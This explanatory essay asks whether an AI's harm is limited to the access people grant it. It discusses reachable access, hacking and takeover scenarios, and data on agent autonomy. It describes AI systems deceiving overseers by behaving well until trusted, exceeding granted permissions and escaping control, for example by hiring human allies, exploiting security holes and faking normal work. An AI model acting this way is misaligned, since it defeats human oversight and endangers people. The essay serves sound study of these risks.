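# Is an AI limited to the powers people give it? Hacking, automated factories and the limits of restricted access

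## What does it mean for an AI to have only the powers it is given?

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now write software, search the web, answer customers and place orders, and people disagree about how much harm they could do. Many hold that an AI can do only as much harm as the powers people give it allow. A program that answers questions about tax law cannot open the gates of a dam, however clever its answers are, because nobody has connected it to a dam. If they are right, people can keep the risk small by withholding the dangerous connections. Judging the claim requires knowing what people give an AI when they set it up, since most of these systems start from a program that can only produce text.

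### How text becomes action

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers make one by running a large network of simple numerical units over an enormous body of writing and adjusting the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights, until the outputs are good. The finished model is in effect a file of numbers. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, gives the example of a model in cold storage, which has the abilities of a chatbot but cannot chat with anyone until somebody loads and runs it.

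A running model still produces only text. If that text contains the words "delete the file", a file is deleted only if another program reads the words and carries them out. That program is ordinary software that a developer has written and connected to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, therefore distinguishes between models and systems. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

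An agent is a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision. In a typical design it works as a loop:

1. The software sends the model a text that contains the user's goal, a list of available tools and the format for requesting one.
2. The model produces text. If the text contains a request in the right format, the software picks it out and runs the matching tool, which might fetch a web page, run some code or send an email.
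3. The software adds the result to the text and sends the whole back to the model, which may then request another tool.

The loop runs until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit set by the developer. Every action the model takes passes through a tool that somebody installed. Without an email tool, a request to send an email is just text and has no effect. This is largely why the claim that an AI has only the powers it is given sounds so plausible to people who have built such systems. But some tools allow much more than others. A weather tool can only look up the weather, while a tool that runs any code the model writes can do whatever the computer it runs on can do.

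### Capability, access and permission

A capability is something a system could do if it had the means. The "Loss of Control Playbook" from the research organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, with enough resources and with users who know how to get its best work. A model that can write working attack code has that capability even on a computer with no network connection, where the code can't hurt anyone. Similarly, Sharkey and colleagues point out that a system may have the skill to browse the web but be unable to use it without an internet connection.

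Bengio and colleagues define access as the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world. Their examples include internet connections, cloud computing (rented computers in somebody else's data centre) and links to outside software. They also count personal conversations with users, so a chatbot with no tools still has one channel, the person reading the screen. Stix and colleagues, following Sharkey and colleagues, use the word "affordances" to mean much the same as "access".

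A permission authorises a system to use a channel for a particular kind of action, such as making a payment, opening an account or running code. Stix and colleagues use the example of a social media site to distinguish permission from access. A system may be able to open and read the site but lack permission to post. Another may have permission to post but no connection to the site, so it cannot use that permission.

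Their definition of permission includes both what a system is authorised to do and what its developers have enabled it to do. If the site's software rejects every post from the account, the missing permission is a barrier. But if the developer has only written "do not post" in the instructions, the missing permission is a rule, and a system that breaks it can still post. People who speak of the powers an AI "has" often mean what the rules allow it to do, which limits the AI only if it complies.

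Bengio and colleagues list another feature of a deployment, criticality, which is the importance of the things the AI system interacts with. Power grids, financial systems and cloud platforms rank high. Stix and colleagues instead use "deployment context", which covers both where an AI is used and what it does there. An AI that transcribes old documents in a military archive and one that takes part in military targeting both work for the armed forces, but a malfunction in targeting could kill people. Access thus determines whether a channel is available to misuse, and criticality affects how bad that misuse would be.

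Access, permission and deployment context are practical to work with because people can decide them today. Stix and colleagues note that researchers disagree about which capabilities, at what level and in what combination, would let an AI escape human control. Researchers also disagree about which propensities, or behavioral tendencies, would matter. But anyone can list the tools a company has connected to an agent and remove some. Stix and colleagues recommend doing this according to least privilege, an old computer security principle that a program should get only the access its task requires.

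### The argument in steps

With these terms, the claim that an AI has only the powers people give it becomes an argument:

1. An AI system can affect something outside itself only through a channel.
2. People supply the channels.
3. People can choose which channels to supply and which to withhold.
4. Therefore the choices people make set a ceiling on the harm the system can do.

Premise 1 is nearly trivial, since it means only that software works by physical and digital causes. Miller and Shapiro make the same assumption in *Paradigm Regained*, a paper on computer security. In their model of a computer, a program can change the outside world only by sending a message to an output device it can reach. Writers who take the worst outcomes seriously do not deny the premise either. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list access among the conditions for a catastrophe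 caused by an autonomous AI, and they reject the simple inference that a more capable AI is more dangerous. However, an AI may have a channel that nobody has noticed. Miller and Shapiro leave aside covert channels, in which programs pass information through things their designers never meant for communication, such as the time a computation takes.

The dispute starts with the claim that people supply the channels. This is at least roughly true when someone switches a system on, but it may not stay true, because some channels open others. Stix and colleagues mention systems that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials (the passwords and keys that let a user in). Such a system could use the access people gave it to allot itself more computing power or raise its own level of privilege. Stix and colleagues also ask deployers to account for future systems that manipulate poorly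 informed users into granting more access. A person does supply the new channel in that case, but it would be odd to count this as the kind of careful choice the argument relies on.

Another difficulty with the claim that people can choose an AI's powers is that many different people do the choosing. One company trains the model, another builds a product on it, a customer connects the product to a mailbox, and an employee of that customer decides what goes into the mailbox. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, whoever has the hardware to run it decides its access. Each of these people makes a choice, but perhaps nobody chooses the full set of powers the AI ends up with. Withholding powers also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues observe that keeping AI out of critical settings may mean losing benefits, and that companies may come under pressure to cut back on restrictions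 that are costly or slow to develop.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion only sets an upper limit on what an AI can do, and that limit can be high. An agent that helps to run a power grid could cause a long blackout without exceeding its permissions. The argument shows that the risk is small only if people do in fact withhold dangerous powers, and that claim about their behavior needs its own evidence. The limit must also include what people do with the AI's output. If a chatbot can only display text, a user can still ask it for attack code and run the code on his own machine, supplying the access the chatbot lacks.

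Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control, by which they mean that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they "have or can gain" the access to do damage. All three conditions must hold at once, so if the argument works, people could prevent a loss of control by keeping access within safe limits. They would not need to settle what a system is able to do or how it tends to behave, which are the matters researchers are least certain about. But the third condition also covers access that a system *can gain*, and the argument's supporters and critics disagree about this kind of access.

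### Granted and reachable access

Suppose a small firm sets up an AI assistant to handle routine letters and lets it only read a shared folder and send email. Years earlier, a bookkeeper saved a note in that folder with the password for the firm's payment system. The system accepts emailed orders from anyone who quotes the password, so the assistant can also order payments, a power the firm did not grant it.

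Granted access is the access that the people responsible for a system meant it to have. Reachable access is all the access the system is capable of obtaining from its starting point, whether or not it was granted. Sharkey and colleagues make a closely related distinction between behaviours. A system's contextual capabilities are the things it can do right now with the means it has. Its reachable capabilities also include whatever it could do with further means that it could make available to itself. For example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator there, so adding them is a reachable capability.

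Nothing malfunctioned in the firm's case. The folder opened for a reader who had permission to open it, the email went out from an account with permission to send, and the payment system accepted a correct password. Security researchers have long known this pattern. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, which cover what it may do to the things it can access directly, from its authority, which covers every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. In their example, a program called Alice has permission to read a file and a program called Bob does not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission. They also complain that ordinary programs run with far more authority than they need. A game of Solitaire on an early 2000s desktop computer needed to draw in its window, respond to the player and perhaps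 save a game, but it ran with all the player's authority, so it could have searched the player's email and sold what it found without breaking any of the machine's rules. They add that access to data depends on knowledge, not permission, so a program that can work out a secret number has it. A password is this kind of data.

Let G be the set of channels that people granted the system. The reachable set, R, contains G, every channel the system could open by using those in G, every channel it could open by using those, and so on until no new channels turn up. The argument takes the worst that could happen through G as the ceiling on harm, but the true ceiling is the worst that could happen through R. The two ceilings are the same if R and G are the same set, as they would be if the bookkeeper had kept the password at home. They are also the same if the extra channels in R are harmless, as they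 would be if the password opened only the canteen menu. In every other case, the argument gives a ceiling that is too low.

People can find out G by reading a settings page. R is harder to find out because it depends on everything the settings give access to. An employee who adds a new file to the folder can enlarge R without changing any permissions. R also depends on the model's capability, so permissions that were safe for last year's model may be unsafe for its successor. In the example, an assistant too weak to recognise a password reaches only two channels. If the firm replaces it with a better model and leaves every setting alone, the new one reaches three.

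The rule of least privilege does not solve the problem by itself. Miller and Shapiro note that it is unclear whether the rule means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. The firm followed the rule if it means least permission, since an assistant that answers letters needs the files and the email account, but not if it means least authority, because the job never required the power to make payments. There are some formal results on whether anyone can calculate in advance how far access will spread from a given starting point.

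A system may never use a channel it can reach. The firm's assistant might file letters for ten years without touching the note. Stix and colleagues nonetheless focus on what a system could do. They call it a "state of vulnerability" when an advanced system has acquired, or could acquire by itself, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. In their account, people may hand over the access step by step so that the system can do more for them, or the system may exploit weaknesses to get resources that nobody intended it to have. In November 2025 they described the second route as possible for highly advanced future systems but did not estimate its likelihood.

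Hacking, the ability most relevant to this route, means exploiting weaknesses in a computer, network or program, typically to gain access without authorisation. The assistant in the example needed the bookkeeper to be careless. A system that hacks well depends much less on such luck, because it can look for flaws in any software it can reach through its granted channels, take control of a machine, and repeat the process using that machine's connections. The better it hacks, the larger R becomes, while G does not change.

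Controlling automated factories would change what an AI could do with the access it has. An AI that had broken into thousands of computers would still need people to keep the power stations running, repair the machines and make new chips. If people stopped doing this work, the AI would eventually stop running. If the AI also controlled factories and robots that could do the work and build more factories and robots, it would depend on people less, and with enough of these machines it could stop depending on them entirely.

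## Who argues that this keeps the risk limited, and how strong is their case?

Several scholars expect the danger from AI to stay limited because AI systems depend on people for their access and for the machines they run on. Some expect people to test a system before trusting it with anything important. Others point to physical limits, such as a program's inability to mine copper or lay a cable. These scholars mostly want to rule out human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and they don't claim that AI is harmless. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues grant that AI systems could accidentally cause many deaths, potentially millions, and add that the more likely cause would be a flawed and not very intelligent system.

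### Would anyone hand over control untested?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that human caution would limit the risk. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he ridicules the assumption that people could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. He has a fair point about engineering. Building a jet engine and testing one require much the same knowledge, and people who lack it rarely get as far as a working engine.

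But people can hand over access gradually. A company might connect an agent to a mailbox, like the results, and connect it to the accounting system three months later. Each step may be sensible and may even follow a test. The customer takes these steps, not Pinker's clever designers, and may not know what else the accounting system gives the agent access to.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that handing over power gradually makes people safer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that a system must perform reliably in minor jobs long before anyone lets it make important decisions. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it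 down and redesign it. On this view, the AI in the famous thought experiment, which turns the whole world into paperclips, would never be given enough power to do so, because earlier versions would have failed at simpler tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the field. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause Waymo's success. A handful of companies is a small sample, though, and they give a counterexample themselves. Social media companies arguably neglected safety and prospered, partly because social harms are harder to trace to a product than car crashes are. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social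 media. An agent that slowly collects permissions inside a company's network seems closer to social media, since it causes no visible harm for a long time. They also leave out military AI, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study, although armies control some of the access that people worry about most.

Staged trust works less well against a system that behaves well while it has little access and differently once it has more. Researchers call this behaviour deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception but consider it "a mere engineering problem", if an important one. Developers can look inside the system, use other AI to detect deception, and put further defences around it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, rejects the thesis that control is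 enough without alignment (making a system's aims match those of the people it works for). oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't show AI to be continuous with earlier technologies.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether good behavior when little is at stake predicts good behavior when a lot is at stake. In people, it does so only roughly. Embezzlers, for example, have usually kept honest books for years, because otherwise nobody would have trusted them with the money.

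### Small jobs and limited means

Designers can make caution easier by building systems that need little access. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that a highly capable AI could be a large collection of services, rather than the single agent pursuing broad goals that many writers had assumed. Each service would take on a bounded task, work with bounded resources and deliver a result. One might design a bridge and another might check the design, and neither would need a bank account or long-term plans. Services could even carry out research on better AI. Together they might do everything that people hope for from a superintelligence, although no single service would have the means to do great harm.

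Whether people will build AI like this depends partly on convenience. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares agents with people who use AI as a tool. An agent can fit every step to the final goal, whereas a tool handles one piece of the work in isolation and always takes some effort to pick up. Grace guesses that multiplying fast in one's head, rather than getting out a calculator, helps a person buy cheaper groceries. It hardly helps with a large financial decision, because anybody will fetch the calculator for that. If she is right, people lose little by keeping big decisions away from agents. The pressure to use agents is then strongest in small, quick, frequent tasks, which are also the ones nobody has time to check step by step.

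Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody will check each step an AI takes. They argue that a person who must approve everything becomes a rubber stamp or loses business to a less careful competitor. They would rather borrow controls from older branches of engineering, including circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, monitoring that calls in a human when the system behaves unexpectedly, least privilege, and software that lets people reverse what an AI has done. Organisations can adopt all of these now, which is an advantage over plans that depend on a breakthrough. But least privilege in its usual form limits only what a system is permitted to do, and the system may be able to reach more than that.

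### Intelligence without hands

Even if that caution fails and a very intelligent AI turns against people, it would still need a way to act physically. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, that superior intelligence would not by itself give a machine physical power. According to a news summary by Tess Malone, his point is that AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own. Mueller had made the case earlier in a white paper. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), he blamed the fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) on several linked fallacies, including the idea that a machine can have general intelligence, and anthropomorphism,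 the habit of crediting machines with human traits.

The argument depends heavily on the words "on its own". A general doesn't fight on his own either; he gives orders, and other people drive the tanks. If an AI can pay people, deceive them, or send commands to machines they have already connected, it doesn't need hands. Mueller's point is an objection to the idea that a machine could become powerful merely by thinking, which some takeover stories come close to assuming. It doesn't establish how much power a machine could get through people and connected equipment.

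Richards and colleagues examine the dependence in more detail. They assume for the sake of argument that somebody builds a superintelligence, then consider how one species has driven another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. On each path they find checkpoints where people would see the danger growing and could step in.

Those who consider the risk limited argue that an AI would have little reason to compete with people for resources while they supply its energy and chips. It could do without people only if the whole chip supply chain ran without human labour, and robotics is advancing more slowly than software. Hunting people would require autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments would first have to build and hand over. Environmental harm from AI's growing energy use would require new construction, and "data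 centers do not build themselves". In the meantime, they argue, a superintelligence would try to preserve people because it would recognise that it needs them, as people need oxygen-producing plants.

A checkpoint helps only if people are willing to stop there, and they will have reasons to go on, because automated mines save money and autonomous weapons could win wars. The comparison with plants is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people need plants but have still cleared many forests, keeping the crops they use. An AI that depended on people would have a reason to keep some of them working, but not to leave them in charge.

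Richards and colleagues consider the objection that an AI could manipulate people into building its power stations or firing weapons for it. They propose handling manipulation the way organisations handle phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords), with training and filtering software. This would surely help, but although a bank can survive a phishing campaign that fools one customer in a thousand, an AI looking for one accomplice could succeed at that rate.

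Narayanan and Kapoor give the most general version of the argument that an AI's ability to think is separate from its power to act. They distrust the word "intelligence" and use "capability" and "power" instead, defining power as the ability to modify one's environment. In these terms, the fear is that rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that more power then leads to a loss of control. Because they expect capability to rise indefinitely, they think people must intervene at one of these two steps. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to have little hope of stopping the first step, so they try to ensure that a powerful AI will be benign. Narayanan and Kapoor instead try to keep capable systems from becoming powerful. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they have since restated the thesis as a long causal chain between capability and social impact, in which benefits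 and risks appear when people deploy AI.

This works only as long as capability does not itself bring power. An AI that is good at hacking or persuasion can get more access with the same permissions. On hacking, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better AI also helps defenders, who can find and repair flaws in their own systems before an attacker finds them. Google already uses language models this way on open-source software. On persuasion, they predicted in April 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to experiments in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. If both forecasts hold, greater capability will give an AI little extra access, but if either fails, safety can't rest on keeping capability from turning into power, as they propose.

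### One sceptic's correction

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, made the argument in 2023. After the technology changed, he publicly explained what he had got wrong.

*LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023) lists ways humanity might die out within a short time, including nuclear war, biological weapons and extermination by robots, and finds no plausible path by which a large language model (LLM) could cause any of them. It argues that an LLM could not launch missiles unless people built a command system that obeyed a chatbot, and that people so reckless could more easily start the war themselves. An LLM could tell a human what to do, but the essay identifies no way for it to tell a robot. The essay also argues that an LLM might teach terrorists about weapons, but only by repeating what a determined search would find anyway.

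The remaining risk was persuasion. An LLM might conceivably talk people into destroying themselves, but Smith argued that cults and despots already do this, and that everyone would be on guard if a model started with less harmful bad advice. Smith also pointed out that LLMs ran only when a person asked them something.

Earlier in the same post, he dismissed a story in which AI systems break into a bank, steal millions and pay for a deadly germ to be made and released. He wrote that LLMs could do hardly any of this, and that they couldn't interface with a banking system "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do."

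Three years later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), Smith stood by his claims about chatbots but withdrew those about language models. A chatbot is only one thing people can make from a language model. Computer code is also a language, and it is easier to learn in one respect, because running a program shows whether it works. Developers had since found it fairly simple to let a model write code and act through it from start to finish. Smith had not foreseen this and thought he probably should have.

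His mistake in 2023 was the word "exactly". Developers built agents to write and run code for ordinary programming, and gave them computers with network connections. This general channel leads towards banks, laboratories and everything else that runs on software, so nobody had to build an AI specifically to rob banks. Only the security of those systems stands in the way, and it sometimes fails, as it did in the 2026 break-ins, when AI agents entered systems without permission. The argument is right that people supplied the first channel, but it was also used for purposes other than the one they supplied it for.

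A blogger's change of mind is weak evidence in itself, and one reader had told him in 2023 that he was refuting a view almost nobody in AI safety held. His original mistake is more instructive, because anyone who infers AI's limits from what the current product does is liable to repeat it.

Smith revised his view only partly. He still considers an army of robots remote, because robotics is rudimentary and for years AI will need people to act for it in the physical world. It also lacks things it would need to survive alone, such as a long memory. He worries somewhat about AI disabling the software in farm machinery. His greatest fear is a human terrorist who uses AI to design viruses and to break into automated laboratories that could make them, though he says he is no expert in biology and doesn't know whether this is possible. The AI in this scenario wouldn't need a body or a wish to harm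 anyone, because the terrorist already intends the harm and the laboratories would make the viruses.

He has also come to expect that competition will push people out of any process in which data are plentiful, results are easy to check and nothing physical slows the work down. The whole argument depends on choices like these. He is somewhat reassured that there are several AI companies and none has a monopoly, because if one AI went rogue, people could probably use another to repair the damage. He admits that this would fail if the AI systems colluded.

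### Many copies and no bodies

Holden Karnofsky replies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that an AI needing physical work done might simply hire people to do it. He asks only whether AI systems could overthrow humanity, not whether they would try. He assumes they can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer, but not that they are superintelligent.

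Its strength lies in numbers. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained the first such AI could afterwards run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, with some adjustment. He assumes 10^30 arithmetic operations for the training and 10^14 operations per second for each running copy:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work.

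The developer could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. If the copies earned money, the developer could pay for more computers and run more copies. The inputs to this estimate are very rough guesses, but even if the result is a thousand times too high, the copies would still match Google's workforce.

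Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a vast and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks everyone would be alarmed, whether or not these people had bodies. They could trade on financial markets, sell research, recruit allies and operate robots remotely.

The obvious defence is to switch off the servers. He agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, so in his scenario they need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run computers and factories without interruption. A human ally could acquire one for them out of greed or fear, or because somebody had deceived him. The ally would be the legal owner, so the authorities might see only a business with a lot of computers. Alternatively, AI systems working inside a company could exploit holes in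 its security and fake the signs of normal work while they did something else. Most of the systems would behave well until they had a real chance of winning.

The claim that people supply the channels holds throughout this story. But the landlord decides only about a lease, and the cloud company only about a customer's credit. None of them decides how much power AI should have, yet the maximum harm AI could do still increases.

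One possible response is to run very few such systems. Karnofsky considers this case, which he describes in the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The world would be full of computers for rent, and a single AI that hacked its way out could copy itself onto some of them, recruit a few people and start earning money. Restricting the number of AI systems therefore makes the security around each one more important.

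### From a rented server to victory

Karnofsky's account moves quickly from a rented server to overwhelming military force, and much of the difficulty lies in the steps between them. Designing a weapon is only the start of making one. The American F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten to build and fit out. Engineers spend much of that time on tests, materials and skills that workers learn only through practice, and a million extra planners could not do all of that work for them. Adding researchers does not reliably speed up discovery either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations and found that new ideas are less likely to break through in fields that publish more papers. An AI that paid people to help it would also need money, and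 governments can freeze accounts.

These obstacles matter most for plans that need new technology. Smith quotes one such story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, in which an AI orders proteins by email, bribes somebody to mix them and obtains a microscopic factory. The story leaves out how the AI would get the design right without years of experiments. Karnofsky also lists other routes, such as disabling other people's equipment or making a deal with a government that already has an army. The fifteen years of the F-35 are not relevant to these. Slowness also helps people only if they notice what is going on.

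Grace argues that people get most of their power from their place in society. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do this because millions of other people have discovered and built things, and society lets him buy a share of them. A human-level AI would also get most of its power from its place in society, which people may choose to limit. It may own no property and earn no wages, with the proceeds of its work going to its owners. In her view, brilliance alone would not make up for this, since the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years even with John von Neumann's help.

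This is a good reply to stories about a single brilliant machine, but Grace makes an exception for an entity on the scale of a whole society, which is what Karnofsky describes. She also expects AI systems to be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating. They still disagree about whose work the copies would do. Grace pictures them working mostly for their owners, with too little effort going into gaining power for it to happen quickly, while Karnofsky pictures them diverting their owners' resources or finding new ones.

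She also doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also matter, and an AI might start with none of them. However, an AI might be able to run a million copies of itself, which no person can do.

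Her comparison with corporations is the hardest to answer. Corporations pursue goals that differ slightly from humanity's, can do things no individual can, and seek power, yet people have kept them more or less in check. Anyone who argues that AI will take over should explain why corporations haven't. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, suggested that corporations are limited because they consist of people, who have conflicting interests, can refuse to take part, and eventually leak secrets, while copies of one AI wouldn't have these problems working together. If so, a corporation that replaced its staff with AI would lose one of its current restraints.

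An AI might also be bad at conquest. *The bullseye framework*, another essay on that forum, argues that training removes the flaws that matter for a system's job and leaves the rest. Bobby Fischer, for example, played superb chess while believing in wild conspiracies. Nobody trains an AI to take over the planet, so its first attempt might fail and warn people, who would then monitor AI more closely. A reply to the essay notes that developers may well train the component skills for ordinary reasons, including strategic planning, getting people to cooperate and controlling physical systems. Karnofsky expects some warning signs too, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from quiet to open fighting very fast.

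Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. The missing steps support this conclusion because they make a sudden victory by a lone machine look improbable, but they don't show that an AI will stay within the access people intended.

### The facts in dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that a program without channels can do harm, or that AI has stopped improving. The case for limited risk turns on claims that observation can support or undermine:

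1. Organisations, including armies, make an AI prove itself in small matters before they give it access to large ones, even when a rival moves faster.
2. A system that behaves well with little access goes on behaving well with more.
3. Defenders repair security flaws faster than AI systems can exploit them. Otherwise it matters much less how carefully people ration access, because a system can take what nobody gave it.
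4. An AI would find it hard to get people to do its physical work by paying, deceiving or threatening them.
5. Machines that could do this work without people are a long way off, and people would notice them coming and be willing to intervene.

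## Which powers are people giving AI systems, and why do they keep giving more?

Businesses and private users already let AI agents run programs, browse the web, send email, move money and edit company records. Nobody keeps a register of what each agent may do, so the extent of this access is hard to measure. Researchers have counted the tools that developers publish for agents, read the manuals of leading products, studied the records of one AI company and surveyed managers. Each method misses a good deal, but together they show that the access people grant is growing fast in software work and slowly in jobs where a mistake could injure someone.

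### The tools that developers connect

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, covers 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. A small program called an MCP server offers an agent one or more tools, such as one to search a firm's files or book a meeting. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

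Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over the 16 months, mainly because developers adopted tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools like these grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads. An agent with a browser can try any website that a person could use, so it is hard to work out what it can access.

The number of servers with a payment tool rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, roughly in line with the total number of public tools, which grew about 36-fold. Software development and other IT work still account for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Outside finance, Stein found few tools for high-stakes work. Some help manage medication, file taxes or navigate drones, but even in high-stakes occupations, tools tend to do the less risky parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but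 do not authorise prescriptions.

A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not that an agent used it, and developers may try a tool once and forget it. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, and each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server. The count also leaves out tools that companies build for themselves, which are presumably the ones that connect agents to payrolls and production lines.

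Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to actual use. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) from customers who build their own products on Claude. It had Claude rate the risk of each call and how independently the agent was acting. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Smaller groups of calls retrieved patients' medical records, traded cryptocurrency, or moved laboratory containers of metallic sodium, which reacts violently with water. The laboratory calls scored fairly low on autonomy, which suggests that a person was giving explicit instructions. Some of these actions may have been simulated, since Anthropic cannot tell, for example, whether a trade that Claude ordered took place.

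About 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample, including ordinary ones like emailing a customer. Anthropic sees only its own traffic and relies on its own model for the ratings. It also can't see what its customers check afterwards, so it may undercount human review.

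None of these figures measures military use. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop agents for its work. The contracts don't show which weapons or command systems, if any, those agents can reach.

### How closely people watch

Access matters less if a person approves each use of it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only observes. Ordinary chat assistants are at the lower levels and browser agents are at levels 4 and 5. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. The agent in Perplexity's Comet browser carries on without asking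 once the user has made a request.

Agents for businesses often start without a request. A firm sets one up to respond to an event, such as a new email or a change in a database, and it then runs in the background. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically can act without approval. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, while four others ran autonomously with no documented stop option. These findings come from public documents and product demonstrations, not from tests, so some products may have an undocumented stop button. Staufer and colleagues asked the companies for corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

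Users can also change whatever the manual describes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve each action unless the user told it not to. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.)

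Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This seems plausible for a programmer sitting at a screen, but this kind of supervision works less well at night or when a harmful step takes half a second. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

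By the summer many users were letting Claude Code act without asking them first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions begin with the permission checks switched off. In June, nearly half the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. From 14 August, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier, a model trained to sort things into categories, now reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users can still approve every step, but they now have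 to select that option.

Large companies are moving in the same direction, although the evidence about them is less detailed. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said they were scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, weighted by each country's share of world output. The answers are managers' own accounts of their firms, and they show little about how much access the agents have, because a company could be scaling agents by giving 10,000 employees one that only searches the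 staff handbook.

### Why one grant leads to another

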